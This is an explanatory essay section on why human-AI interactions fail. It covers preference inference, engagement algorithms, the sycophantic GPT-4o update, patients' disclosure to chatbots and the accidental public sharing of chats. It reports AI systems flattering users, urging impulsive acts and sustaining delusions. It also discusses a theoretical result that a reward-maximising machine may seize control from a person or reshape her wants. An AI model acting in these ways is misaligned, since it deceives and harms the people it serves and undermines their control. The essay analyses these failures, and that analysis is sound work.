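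Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is 700 in every million. Many of them would have been ill anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the company's automated test rated an updated GPT-5 as behaving as intended 92% of the time, up from 27% for the previous version. Clinicians found a more modest improvement, with 39% fewer undesirable responses from the updated model than from GPT-4o.

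OpenAI also reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations, but its tests were about self-harm and suicide, so the figure is not evidence about delusions. The results in OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) are not evidence about delusions either. ChatGPT can now use short notes about earlier warning signs, even from separate conversations. In the company's tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others.

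These are the company's own tests, and they measure what ChatGPT writes rather than what users come to believe, but they suggest that a developer can weaken a loop by changing how the model responds. Mehta and colleagues' results suggest that one way to do this is to test whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing something false. Most tests check only whether it avoids doing so.

### Which errors compound

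Human and machine errors compound most clearly in the Oxford results on medical conditions. Users' incomplete messages led to poorer suggestions from the models, and users were then not equipped to choose between the right and wrong ones. The results on level of care look more like machine error alone. Given the full scenario with no human involved, the models chose wrongly in 43.7% of cases, compared with about 57% for people using them. Most of the users' errors would have remained even with perfect communication, so the obvious remedy is a more accurate model.

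The Claude conversations contain both kinds. When a model invents a fact in response to a clear request, the error is the machine's alone, although the user may still fail to catch it. When Claude misread a vague request, the human and machine errors probably compounded, though the doubts about the labels apply here. The delusional spirals are the best evidence that errors compound over time, but they come from 19 unusual people, and causation has not been fully established.

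Even where errors compound, changing one side may be enough. A loop stops if either party breaks it, just as either better software or an attentive operator would have saved Elaine Herzberg. If chatbots sustain delusions mainly by staying consistent with their own earlier messages, developers may be able to prevent much of the harm without changing the users. It is harder to see how they could do the same for a patient who reads the right advice and doesn't take it.

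## Whether a system can work out what people want

Suppose a chatbot tells the woman with the headache to go to hospital, and she goes to bed instead. She may have understood the risk and preferred it to a night in a waiting room, or she may have wanted above all to be safe and misjudged the danger. The chatbot should probably respect her choice in the first case and argue harder in the second, but the record of the conversation could be identical in both.

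People who expect better models to cope with unpredictable users assume that a good enough model could tell these cases apart. Its ability to do so depends on what evidence it has about what the user wants.

### What people say, do and approve

What people say is the most direct evidence of what they want, but they leave things out of their requests. Someone who asks whether stress can cause headaches probably also wants to know whether she is in danger. People's statements about their own values are not very stable either. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite research in which changing the order of the questions changed the answers.

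What people do is easier to collect than what they say, because websites and apps record it automatically. A preference inferred from behaviour is called a revealed preference, a concept developed by the economist Paul Samuelson. Inferring preferences this way works well enough for someone who buys the same tea every week, but badly when people act on impulse or on a false belief. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone who misses a goal within reach did not necessarily want to miss it.

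People express approval when they press a thumbs-up button or pick the better of two replies. Their approval records how a reply seemed when they read it, but a reply can please someone without being good for them. The woman might well give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that told her it was only stress, and she would not come back to change her rating if she were in intensive care the next morning.

### Crisps, salad and engagement

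Online platforms rely heavily on what people do to work out what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how this can go wrong even if a platform's only goal is its users' happiness. They compare the platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. A host who goes by behaviour will refill the bowl, though the guest may be hoping that somebody moves it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

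Their mathematical model gives each user two selves. The impulsive self moves on to the next video whenever the current one appeals to it. The considered self decides whether to visit the platform at all, and whether to stay whenever impulse is not in control. Let *q* be the chance, after each video, that the considered self still wants more, and let *p* be the chance that impulse carries the user on regardless. On average, the user wants 1/(1 − *q*) videos and then watches another *p*/(1 − *p*) that are worth nothing to the considered self. If a wanted video is worth *v*, and the time spent on any video is worth *W*, the net benefit of a visit is:

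*v*/(1 − *q*) − *W*[1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)]

The table sets *v* at 3 and *W* at 1, which are made-up values.

| Content | *p* | Videos wanted | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| More worthwhile | 0.5 | 13 | 14 | 25 |
| More compulsive | 0.9 | 5 | 14 | 1 |
| More compulsive still | 0.95 | 5 | 24 | −9 |

A platform that counts videos cannot distinguish the second row from the third. Both changes raise viewing from 6 videos to 14, but one nearly triples the benefit to the user and the other removes almost all of it. If the platform becomes still more compulsive, the considered self will foresee a loss and stop visiting. This would explain why some of the heaviest users of social media, who had seemed to be the most satisfied, suddenly delete their accounts.

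Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms find out which content people consume on impulse, as they might eat crisps, and rely on engagement only for the rest. Platforms could identify the impulsive content by, for example, combining behavioural data with a small amount of other evidence. The proposal assumes that what people want on reflection is what they actually want. Most people would probably agree, but nobody could derive that assumption from viewing figures.

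### What Twitter users said about their feeds

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the behaviour of users on Twitter, now called X, with what they said they wanted. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would take actions such as replying, retweeting or lingering for at least two minutes. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. For each one, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown, and also gathered the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

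The differences between the algorithm's choices and the latest tweets are in standard deviations, which measure how much the ratings normally vary. By convention, researchers call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
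| Readers' feelings about their own opponents | −0.17 |
| Readers wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Readers wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it, which suggests that they preferred it. When asked, however, they liked its choices only very slightly more overall, and liked its political choices less. The researchers had expected the algorithm to make people happier and less angry, because they assumed that pleasant feelings bring users back. People who read its selections did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

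The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see, out of the 20 or so collected. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other political side and hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. What people say they want therefore has its own bias, though a larger pool might have included civil tweets from opponents that participants would have welcomed. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced the hostility without showing people more from their own side.

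The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users generally, and the study measured reactions to individual tweets. It does not show that the algorithm changes anyone's politics. Researchers altered the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users for up to three months and found no significant effect on how much those users disliked the other side. The Twitter study is much better evidence that clicks are a poor guide to what people say they want. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines the same question among 715 American users of X and traces the mismatch to tensions in what people engage with.

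### The GPT-4o update that agreed too much

Chatbot developers make more use of approval, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it misled the company. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

After a model's initial training, OpenAI has it write replies, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

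The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it, while some of the company's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the users and released the update. By Sunday 27 April it could see that this had been a mistake. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, a process that took about a day.

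Users gave honest reactions to single replies, and OpenAI treated these as evidence of what would serve them over weeks. In its first statement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his website, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Thumbs-up ratings may not have been the main cause, since several changes contributed and the company described its assessment as early. But the trial with real users also measured approval, so it could not reveal a fault that users approved of.

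OpenAI fixed the problem in days without needing users to change their behaviour, which is partly an argument for correcting the model. It also promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users like the model. Another remedy would be to ask people for their opinion later, since someone who liked being told to resign immediately may feel differently after a month.

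### Wants that form or change along the way

Asking later helps only if the person has a settled preference, and people often form their preferences while choosing. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An irrelevant number should not have changed the price if they had already settled on one. Likewise, the woman with the headache may have no view about going to hospital until the chatbot raises it, and her view may then depend on whether it says "you could wait and see" or "it would be safest to go now".

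A system can also change what people already want. If an advertiser's software shows people manipulative adverts, the advertiser may conclude from the resulting sales that people really like the product. Twitter's algorithm affects which accounts people discover and follow, so even a plain list of the latest tweets partly reflects what the algorithm showed them earlier. In the delusional spirals, a chatbot may have strengthened the beliefs that made users want it to agree with them.

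*Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes that satisfying people's expressed preferences is not an adequate goal for AI. A system could score perfectly on that goal by helping people get what they want or by shaping them to want what it supplies, and measuring satisfaction more accurately would not show which it had done.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Developers cannot solve these problems with more data alone, because more than one account of a person's wants could still fit after observations in thousands of situations. In inverse reinforcement learning, software watches what a person does and infers the goals behind it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this method cannot work without further assumptions, however much data it has.

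Suppose that someone with a headache has two options, A and B, where A is staying at home and B is going to hospital. A common assumption in this research is that people choose noisily, picking each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value to them. With two options, the rule becomes:

P(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−*bd*))

Here *d* is how much more the person wants A than B, and *b* is how reliably they choose what they want. If *b* is zero, they choose at random. If *b* is large and positive, they nearly always pick the option they want more. If *b* is negative, they tend to pick the one they want less.

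Suppose that, over many similar headaches, this person stays at home 90% of the time. Setting P(A) to 0.9 makes e^(−*bd*) equal to 1/9, so *bd* is the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. We can therefore work out the product *bd* from the person's behaviour, but not *b* or *d* separately.

| *b* | *d* | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | She moderately prefers to stay at home, and usually does what she prefers |
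| 0.1 | 22 | She is desperate to stay at home, but her choices are erratic |
| −1 | −2.2 | She would rather go to hospital, but tends to choose the opposite |

The last row is plausible. Someone who wants hospital care for dangerous headaches, but mistakes the dangerous ones for harmless ones, will keep choosing against her own wishes. All three rows predict the same behaviour, so watching her for another year would not show which one is right. But a chatbot that relied on the first row would reassure her, while one that relied on the last would urge her to go to hospital.

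Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in general, behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants. They divide her into a reward function, which represents her wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her biases. For any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner connects the two, so even a complete description of what she would do in every possible situation cannot rule out any goal. If a system acts on a guess, there is always some set of wants for which the resulting loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

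Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, a principle called Occam's razor. The paper measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce each explanation. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that she wants nothing and just follows fixed rules. Another is that she wants exactly what she does, and so never makes a mistake. The researchers argue, but don't prove, that a realistic account would be longer because it would have to specify all her biases, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Any realistic account also has an opposite that is almost as short, which reverses both her wants and her planner. The row with *b* = −1 is a small example.

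### Assumptions that break the tie

People work out what others want every day, so the problem cannot be hopeless. Armstrong and Mindermann think people can do this because they share what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as behaving sensibly. Software would need such assumptions too, because it cannot deduce them from behaviour.

In the headache example, assuming that people are at least somewhat more likely to choose what they want makes *b* positive, which rules out the last row. To choose between the other two rows, a researcher could offer the same woman an easy choice in which one option is known to be better by 1 on the same scale. She would pick it 73% of the time if *b* is 1, but only 52% of the time if *b* is 0.1. The researcher would also have to know how much she wants the better option, and assume that she is as reliable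 about headaches as about the easy choice. That assumption is doubtful, since most people know much more about money than about brain bleeds.

Software could rank her wants correctly without knowing how reliable she is, as long as *b* is positive and the same for all her choices. An option she picks over staying in 90% of the time (*bd* = 2.2) then beats staying in by twice as much as one she picks 75% of the time (*bd* = 1.1). The ranking would go wrong when her reliability varies from one choice to another, as it does when she understands some of her options and not others.

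When two explanations of what someone wants fit their behaviour equally well, evidence about how they decide can also show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and matching his bet with a strong hand. She may want his money and think she is winning, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he holds the better cards. Someone who could see whether she was calculating from the cards or from his manner could tell which of these opposite wants she had. A chatbot can do something similar by asking the woman why she would rather stay at home. If she replies that the pain has eased and so can't be serious, she has revealed a mistaken belief rather than a preference.

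Modern language models are probably better placed than the software in the proof, because their training text is full of people explaining one another's behaviour, and a model can learn the usual assumptions from it. But people do not all share those assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same acts. A more capable model may be better at applying common assumptions but no better at detecting whether they fit the person it is advising.

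### Machines that stay uncertain and ask

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues, models the problem as a game, now usually called an assistance game. A person and a machine both score points according to what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The machine starts with a range of possibilities and treats what the person does or says as evidence. Learning more helps it score, so asking a question can be its best move. The person also gains by teaching the machine, so she may act differently from how she would alone.

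Suppose someone with a headache tells an AI assistant to clear tomorrow's appointments, one of which is with her doctor. The assistant puts the chance that she wants to cancel that one too at 60%. Cancelling it is worth 10 if she wants that and −20 if she doesn't, and keeping it is worth 0. Cancelling without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. Asking costs her a little trouble, say 1 point. If she always answers correctly, the assistant cancels only when it should, and asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. (All these values are made up.)

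The machine does not have to work out what a person wants from behaviour alone, and its uncertainty gives it a reason to let her correct it. This is a considerable improvement on software that simply acts on its best guess. But the argument assumes that her answers are informative, so it still depends on how reliable she is.

If she is tired and gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, asking is worth:

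0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* − 1 = 5 − 14*e*

At an error rate of 20%, asking her is worth 2.2, and the assistant should still ask. At 40%, asking is worth −0.6, so leaving the appointment alone would have been better. An assistant built to assume she never errs would expect a value of 5 in every case. It would cancel her appointment with complete confidence and have no reason to check again.

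Real people can be less reliable than this. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so a designer who took their approval as proof of what they wanted would have been badly wrong. Asking them more often might only have made them less careful.

Smitha Milli, who later led the Twitter study, worked with Hadfield-Menell, Russell and Anca Dragan on *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), which examines robots that have wrong models of people. When a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers what she wants can do better than one that follows her orders literally. That advantage shrinks if the robot misjudges how rational she is or leaves out something she cares about. The paper suggests that robots should sometimes depart from an order but err on the side of obedience. Armstrong and Mindermann cite it as evidence that a system with a wrong model of what someone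 wants can make disastrous decisions with high confidence.

They also conclude, more disturbingly, that a machine whose goal is to satisfy an irrational person's wants as fully as possible will often do best by taking control away from her. It may also gain by changing her into someone whose wants are very easy to satisfy. Even if it assigned only a small probability to the new wants being genuine, the expected reward could be higher than for serving the old ones, provided that the old ones were still satisfied almost as well. An uncertain machine will ask her what she wants only when asking is the most rewarding thing it can do, so designers would also have to rule out manipulation.

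### Are preferences the right target?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think much of this research has the wrong goal. They object to the widespread view that an AI system should maximise the satisfaction of its user's preferences, or of people's combined preferences if it serves many. This view treats preferences as basic, but preferences follow from people's reasons and values, and may be mistaken, malicious or the product of manipulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align a system with standards suited to its social role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on.

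A triage nurse already works roughly this way. The nurse asks how quickly the pain came on because the job requires it, and does not first estimate whether the patient would like the question. A chatbot held to the same standard could give safe advice to the woman with the headache without working out which row of the table describes her. Bystanders, such as other patients in the queue, would also have a say in setting the standard.

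Role-based standards seem right for warnings and urgent questions, where nearly everyone would agree on what a good adviser does. They are less helpful for choices that properly depend on the individual, such as whether a small chance of finding something serious is worth a night in hospital. A good nurse would ask the patient before applying a standard there, and the standard would have to require the chatbot to find out what the patient wants too. Role-based standards therefore reduce the problem of inferring preferences but don't remove it.

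### How OpenAI's Model Spec handles intent

OpenAI's Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 revision, says models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. Faithfulness to human intent comes first among the Model Spec's five core values.

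Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should consider how a user might respond to more information or more time to think, and raise those points where appropriate. If someone is about to send an angry email, for example, it can mention that they may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of their second thoughts as a decision they have already made. The Spec, as quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), rejects two simpler policies. A model that follows instructions only literally, or "optimizes for immediate approval", fails in cases people did not anticipate, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgement with its own.

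Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should use past conversations and stored memories to help it understand what a user intends. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can ask the model to argue from a particular perspective, but it should not adopt one merely because it predicts that they would like to hear it. If a request is ambiguous, the model should try to cover the likely meanings, ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative.

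The Spec's approach is close to an assistance game, with added rules against flattery and overriding people for their own good. These rules are the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say a developer has to supply. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, the Spec gives weight to considered judgement, but it leaves that judgement to the person.

OpenAI's Spec is a statement of aims, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully meet them. The GPT-4o update broke the version of the Spec then in force, which discouraged sycophancy. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The woman's headache could easily be a difficult case. If she says that she has read the warning and would rather sleep, the Spec's approach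 is for the model to make sure she has understood it and then leave the choice to her. To do that well, the model has to know whether the warning applies to her, which depends on what she tells it.

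## Whether people tell a system what it needs to know

The chatbot can recognise that the warning applies to the woman with the headache only if she tells it that the pain came on within a minute. She may leave this out because she doesn't know it matters, or leave out something else, such as how much she drank that evening, because she is ashamed of it. She may also reveal more than is safe, such as details that would let a stranger work out who she is.

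People can tell a system too little or too much, and fixing one problem can worsen the other. A chatbot that asks more questions will miss fewer facts, but it will also collect more information that could leak.

### Facts that people don't know matter

Elicitation means drawing out unstated facts, and doctors do it by taking a history. In a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Yining Hua and colleagues cite that study in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, which tests whether chatbots also draw out unstated facts before they give advice.

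They wrote four cases that each opened with a short, vague message and revealed the danger later. In July 2026 they ran the cases on three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Each model received every case twice, once alone and once preceded by an instruction. The instruction, which named no illnesses, told the model to ask the few questions most likely to change the urgency before giving advice, to correct unsafe plans, to recommend a suitable level of care and to leave a summary that the patient could read to a clinician.

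| Behaviour | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| First reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| First reply asked at least three questions relevant to urgency | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Model corrected an unsafe plan once the patient stated it | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Conversation contained a summary for a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

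Giving advice first can be acceptable, since sipping water does little harm while a patient answers questions. It becomes dangerous when the advice seems to confirm a harmless explanation and the patient closes the chat. The models were more careful with the case that opened with "chest hurt". Even without the instruction, all three began with emergency warning signs and asked questions. They were quicker to suggest home remedies when a message sounded harmless.

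One of the harmless-sounding messages came from a patient who was throwing up and thought it might be food poisoning. Without the instruction, all three models replied with home care advice and a list of warning signs. One model asked no questions, and none asked about chronic illness or regular medication. In the second message, the patient mentioned being thirsty, tired and unable to keep much down since the night before, which still fits food poisoning. The patient didn't mention a "sugar problem" and a skipped injection until the third message, and added belly pain, strange breathing and a plan to go to sleep in the fourth.

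The patient has diabetes and stopped taking insulin because they weren't eating, which probably seemed sensible. Without enough insulin, the body burns fat for fuel and acids build up in the blood, a condition called diabetic ketoacidosis that can be fatal. The patient had no reason to think the missed insulin was connected with the vomiting.

All three models recognised the danger once they were told about the skipped insulin injection, but the script supplied that fact whether or not they asked. Hua and colleagues therefore repeated the case with a simulated patient, played by a Gemini model, that only answered questions until a point fixed in advance, when it volunteered the skipped insulin. Before that point, diabetes came up in one of the three runs without the instruction and in none of the three with it. In a case of calf pain, the long car ride that suggested a blood clot came up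 in all six runs, perhaps because calf pain has fewer dangerous causes to ask about than vomiting does.

The instruction reliably changed when the models asked questions, but not whether they asked the right ones. The researchers ran each case only once per model and condition, so the difference between one in three and none in three is no evidence that the instruction made matters worse. They also did not compare the models with a nurse. The results show that a model can interpret a fact correctly and still fail to ask for it. They do not show that chatbots usually miss emergencies, because the models' final recommendations were usually cautious.

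People who want to fix the model can fairly call this a problem for developers. MAI-DxO already chooses its own questions well on written cases, and a better instruction might mention diabetes. But a question helps only if the patient answers it. When Hua and colleagues typed the vomiting message into the ordinary ChatGPT window, GPT-5.5 asked about major medical conditions in the second half of the third of four numbered questions, at the end of a long reply. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), a study of AI-led interviews, found that people who received several questions at once sometimes answered only the first part. A patient who did that here would have given their age but not mentioned their diabetes.

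Misleading information can do as much damage as missing information. Hua and colleagues cite a test of ChatGPT's health mode in which family or friends played down the patient's symptoms. In borderline cases, this made the odds of a changed recommendation 11.7 times as high (plausible range 3.7 to 36.6), and most changes were towards less urgent care.

### Writing less for a machine

People may also tell a chatbot less than they would tell a doctor. The University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) describes an experiment that Moritz Reis and colleagues published in Nature Health in May. They asked 500 people to report simulated symptoms of either an unusual headache or a flu-like illness, and led them to believe that either a chatbot or a doctor would read their reports. The reports meant for the chatbot were less suitable for judging how urgently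 the person needed care.

Reports for the chatbot averaged 228.7 characters and reports for the doctor 255.6, a difference of about 11%. Those 27 characters are enough for the sentence the woman with the headache needed to write, "It came on within a minute." Length is only a rough guide, since people may use some of the extra characters for courtesies to a doctor. The fall in suitability matters more, and it also appeared among participants who had the symptoms at the time.

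Reis and colleagues think a likely cause is "uniqueness neglect", the belief that a machine will match a person to a standard pattern and ignore what is particular about them. Somebody who believes this has little reason to type out the particulars. Doubts about the machine's ability to diagnose and worries about privacy may also contribute. These proposed explanations have different remedies. A chatbot that visibly used the details in its reply might overcome the belief in uniqueness neglect, but it would not address worries about privacy.

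Most participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might write more for either reader. The experiment also used written reports, so it cannot show how much missing detail a chatbot would recover by asking follow-up questions. The researchers recommend asking such questions and showing users examples of good descriptions.

### What patients keep from doctors

Patients also withhold information from doctors. Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, surveyed 4,510 American adults in two online samples. In the younger sample, with an average age of 36, 81.1% had at some time avoided telling a clinician at least one of seven kinds of relevant information. In the older sample, aged 50 and over, 61.4% had done so.

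Respondents had most often hidden that they disagreed with the clinician's recommendation (45.7% of the younger sample and 31.4% of the older one) or that they had not understood the instructions (31.8% and 24.3%). Some had hidden that they were not taking a medicine as prescribed (22.5% and 17.6%). Respondents could choose several reasons for each kind of information they had withheld.

| Reason for withholding | Younger sample | Aged 50 and over |
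|---|---|---|
| Did not want a judgement or a lecture | 81.8% | 64.1% |
| Did not want to hear how harmful the behaviour was | 75.7% | 61.1% |
| Embarrassment | 60.9% | 49.9% |
| Did not want to seem a difficult patient | 50.8% | 38.1% |
| Did not want to take up more of the clinician's time | 45.2% | 35.9% |
| Did not think it mattered | 38.6% | 32.9% |
| Did not want it in the medical record | 34.5% | 30.6% |

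The survey counts anyone who had ever withheld something, so its percentages cannot be compared with the Würzburg results to show whether people disclose more to doctors or to chatbots. The samples were not representative, and people who hide things from doctors may also hide them from researchers, which would make the true rates higher.

The reasons patients give for withholding information are more useful for comparing doctors with chatbots. Several concern the doctor's opinion or time, and these may matter less with a chatbot, which has no other patients waiting. A chatbot helps less when someone leaves out a fact because they think it doesn't matter, unless it asks about it. People who don't want something on record may have more reason to withhold it from a chatbot that stores every word than from a doctor who takes brief notes.

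Embarrassment often keeps people from telling clinicians about serious dangers. According to *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*, between 40% and 47.5% of people who had experienced abuse, sexual assault, depression or suicidal thoughts had hidden at least one of them from a clinician. About seven in ten of those who hid something gave embarrassment as a reason.

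### Confiding in machines

If fear of judgement keeps people quiet, they should say more when no human is listening. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, in *It's Only a Computer* (2014), tested this with a virtual interviewer, an animated on-screen figure that asked about people's lives and symptoms, nodded and expressed sympathy. They told some participants that software controlled the figure, and others that a person in another room controlled it and could see and hear them. Independently of what participants had been told, software ran some of the interviews and a human ran the rest.

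Among the 154 people in the analysis, those who believed that software controlled the figure were less afraid of being judged negatively, with an average score of 16.5 against 18.6 for the others. They were also less concerned about making a good impression (56.3 against 59.8). Who actually controlled the figure made no difference to either score. One participant who knew about the observers complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

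These scores are people's own reports of their feelings. A companion study by the same laboratory has better evidence about behaviour. *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests* (Abrams, 2014) reports that people who thought they were alone with a computer showed more intense sadness on their faces. Health Exec's *Patients share more with virtual docs* reports that observers also rated them as more willing to disclose. Gratch and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) in which people revealed more about themselves in computerised questionnaires than in traditional ones, especially about anything illegal, unethical or stigmatised.

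The virtual interviewer was compared only with the same interviewer with a stranger listening in. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, compared a chatbot with a doctor. They asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with a question about whether they ever saw or heard things that others didn't. Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 with a doctor in the room, 4.23 with a doctor who communicated by text and 3.85 with a chatbot.

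The difference between the chatbot and the doctor on text was small enough to be due to chance, so some of the reluctance may come from typing to somebody unseen. The comparison is also less clear because many participants apparently took the text doctor, "Dr. Johnny Doe", for software. When asked whether they had chatted with a machine, participants with the text doctor rated their agreement at 5.12 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.92 for those with the chatbot.

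The experiments are easier to reconcile if people weigh what they fear from a listener against the good they expect from telling it something. A machine reduces the fear of being judged for shameful facts, but it can also reduce the expected benefit of disclosing any fact. Participants in the virtual interview were not seeking treatment, so they had little to lose by confiding in software. Headaches and flu carry little shame, so in the Würzburg experiment a machine could do little to reduce fear, and doubts about its usefulness could have the larger effect. The imagined psychiatric consultation involved both shame and a need for help. Distrust seems to have outweighed the reduced fear of judgement there, although people's guesses about what they would say are weaker evidence than what they actually say.

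On this account, the woman would be less likely to describe her headache fully to a chatbot than to a doctor, because how quickly a pain began is not embarrassing. If she had taken cocaine that evening, which can cause a brain bleed, she might tell the chatbot before telling a doctor. An experiment could test this explanation directly by varying both how shameful the fact is and how much help people expect.

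Smaller studies also found both effects. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, five of 15 participants felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody was observing them, while others gave shallower answers because there was no human listener to satisfy. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), people who kept a diary with a health coaching system told it about anxiety, overwork and the death of a relative, partly because they didn't want to burden their friends. Openness also depended on the kind of information in *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, where people were more comfortable giving a chatbot sensitive health information than information that identified them.

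### Private chats in public

Participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) described how people can confide too much in chatbots. Almost all said they shared more when a chatbot seemed to empathise, and a few avoided voice conversations because it was too easy to let something slip. In 2025, users of two popular chatbots published private conversations on the open internet, many apparently by accident.

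Meta launched its AI app in April 2025 with a Discover feed, where people could post their conversations for others to read. Meta assured users that chats were not public "unless you choose to share them to the feed". By June the feed contained confessions of affairs, medical questions, legal dilemmas and tax records. Android Authority's *Meta AI's public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025) reports that posting took two steps and came with a small disclaimer, but many users seemed to think the Share button saved a chat privately. People logged in with their Instagram or Facebook accounts, and 404 Media's *Meta invents new way to humiliate users with feed of peoples chats* reports that almost all of the sensitive chats were easy to trace to real people.

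Meta pointed out that posting took several steps, but people could still take them by mistake. The security expert Rachel Tobac argued in Wccftech's *Meta adds privacy warning after users unknowingly share sensitive chats publicly* that people don't expect their messages to a chatbot to appear in a social media feed, because other chatbots don't work that way. The Mozilla Foundation's *Meta* (2025), a petition for changes to the app, attributed the mistakes to the lack of clear icons, familiar cues and any strong obstacle to posting.

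Meta added a warning that posts were "public and visible to everyone". According to Engadget's *Meta warns users to 'avoid sharing personal or sensitive information'*, the warning seemed to appear only the first time somebody shared. The feed showed fewer text conversations afterwards, but the bad publicity may have caused that as much as the warning did.

ChatGPT's design was more cautious. Users could share a chat by creating a link to it. A box below the link, unticked by default, offered to "Make this chat discoverable", and smaller text explained that this allowed the chat to appear in web searches. Even so, the magazine Fast Company found nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations on Google (The Washington Times, 2025). Morris (2025), in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*, notes that the chats did not directly identify the users, although several contained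 details that would help somebody to do so. OpenAI at first considered the label "sufficiently clear". It removed the option on 31 July and began working to remove the pages from search results.

In *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*, Willison (2025) defends the people who misread the "discoverable" checkbox. The word is jargon, and to understand it a user had to know that a link can be public yet hard to find, and that a website's owner can control whether search engines list it. People also hurry through dialog boxes. And since hardly anyone would want a private chat on Google, a sensible user might conclude that the checkbox meant something else.

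In both cases users misunderstood the software, but the companies had designed the conditions for the misunderstanding. Meta put a publishing button where people expected privacy and attached their real accounts to what they published. OpenAI offered to list a chat on search engines when someone wanted to send it to a friend. The software did what its labels said, but users thought the buttons did something else. These were therefore interaction failures, which a more accurate language model would not have prevented.

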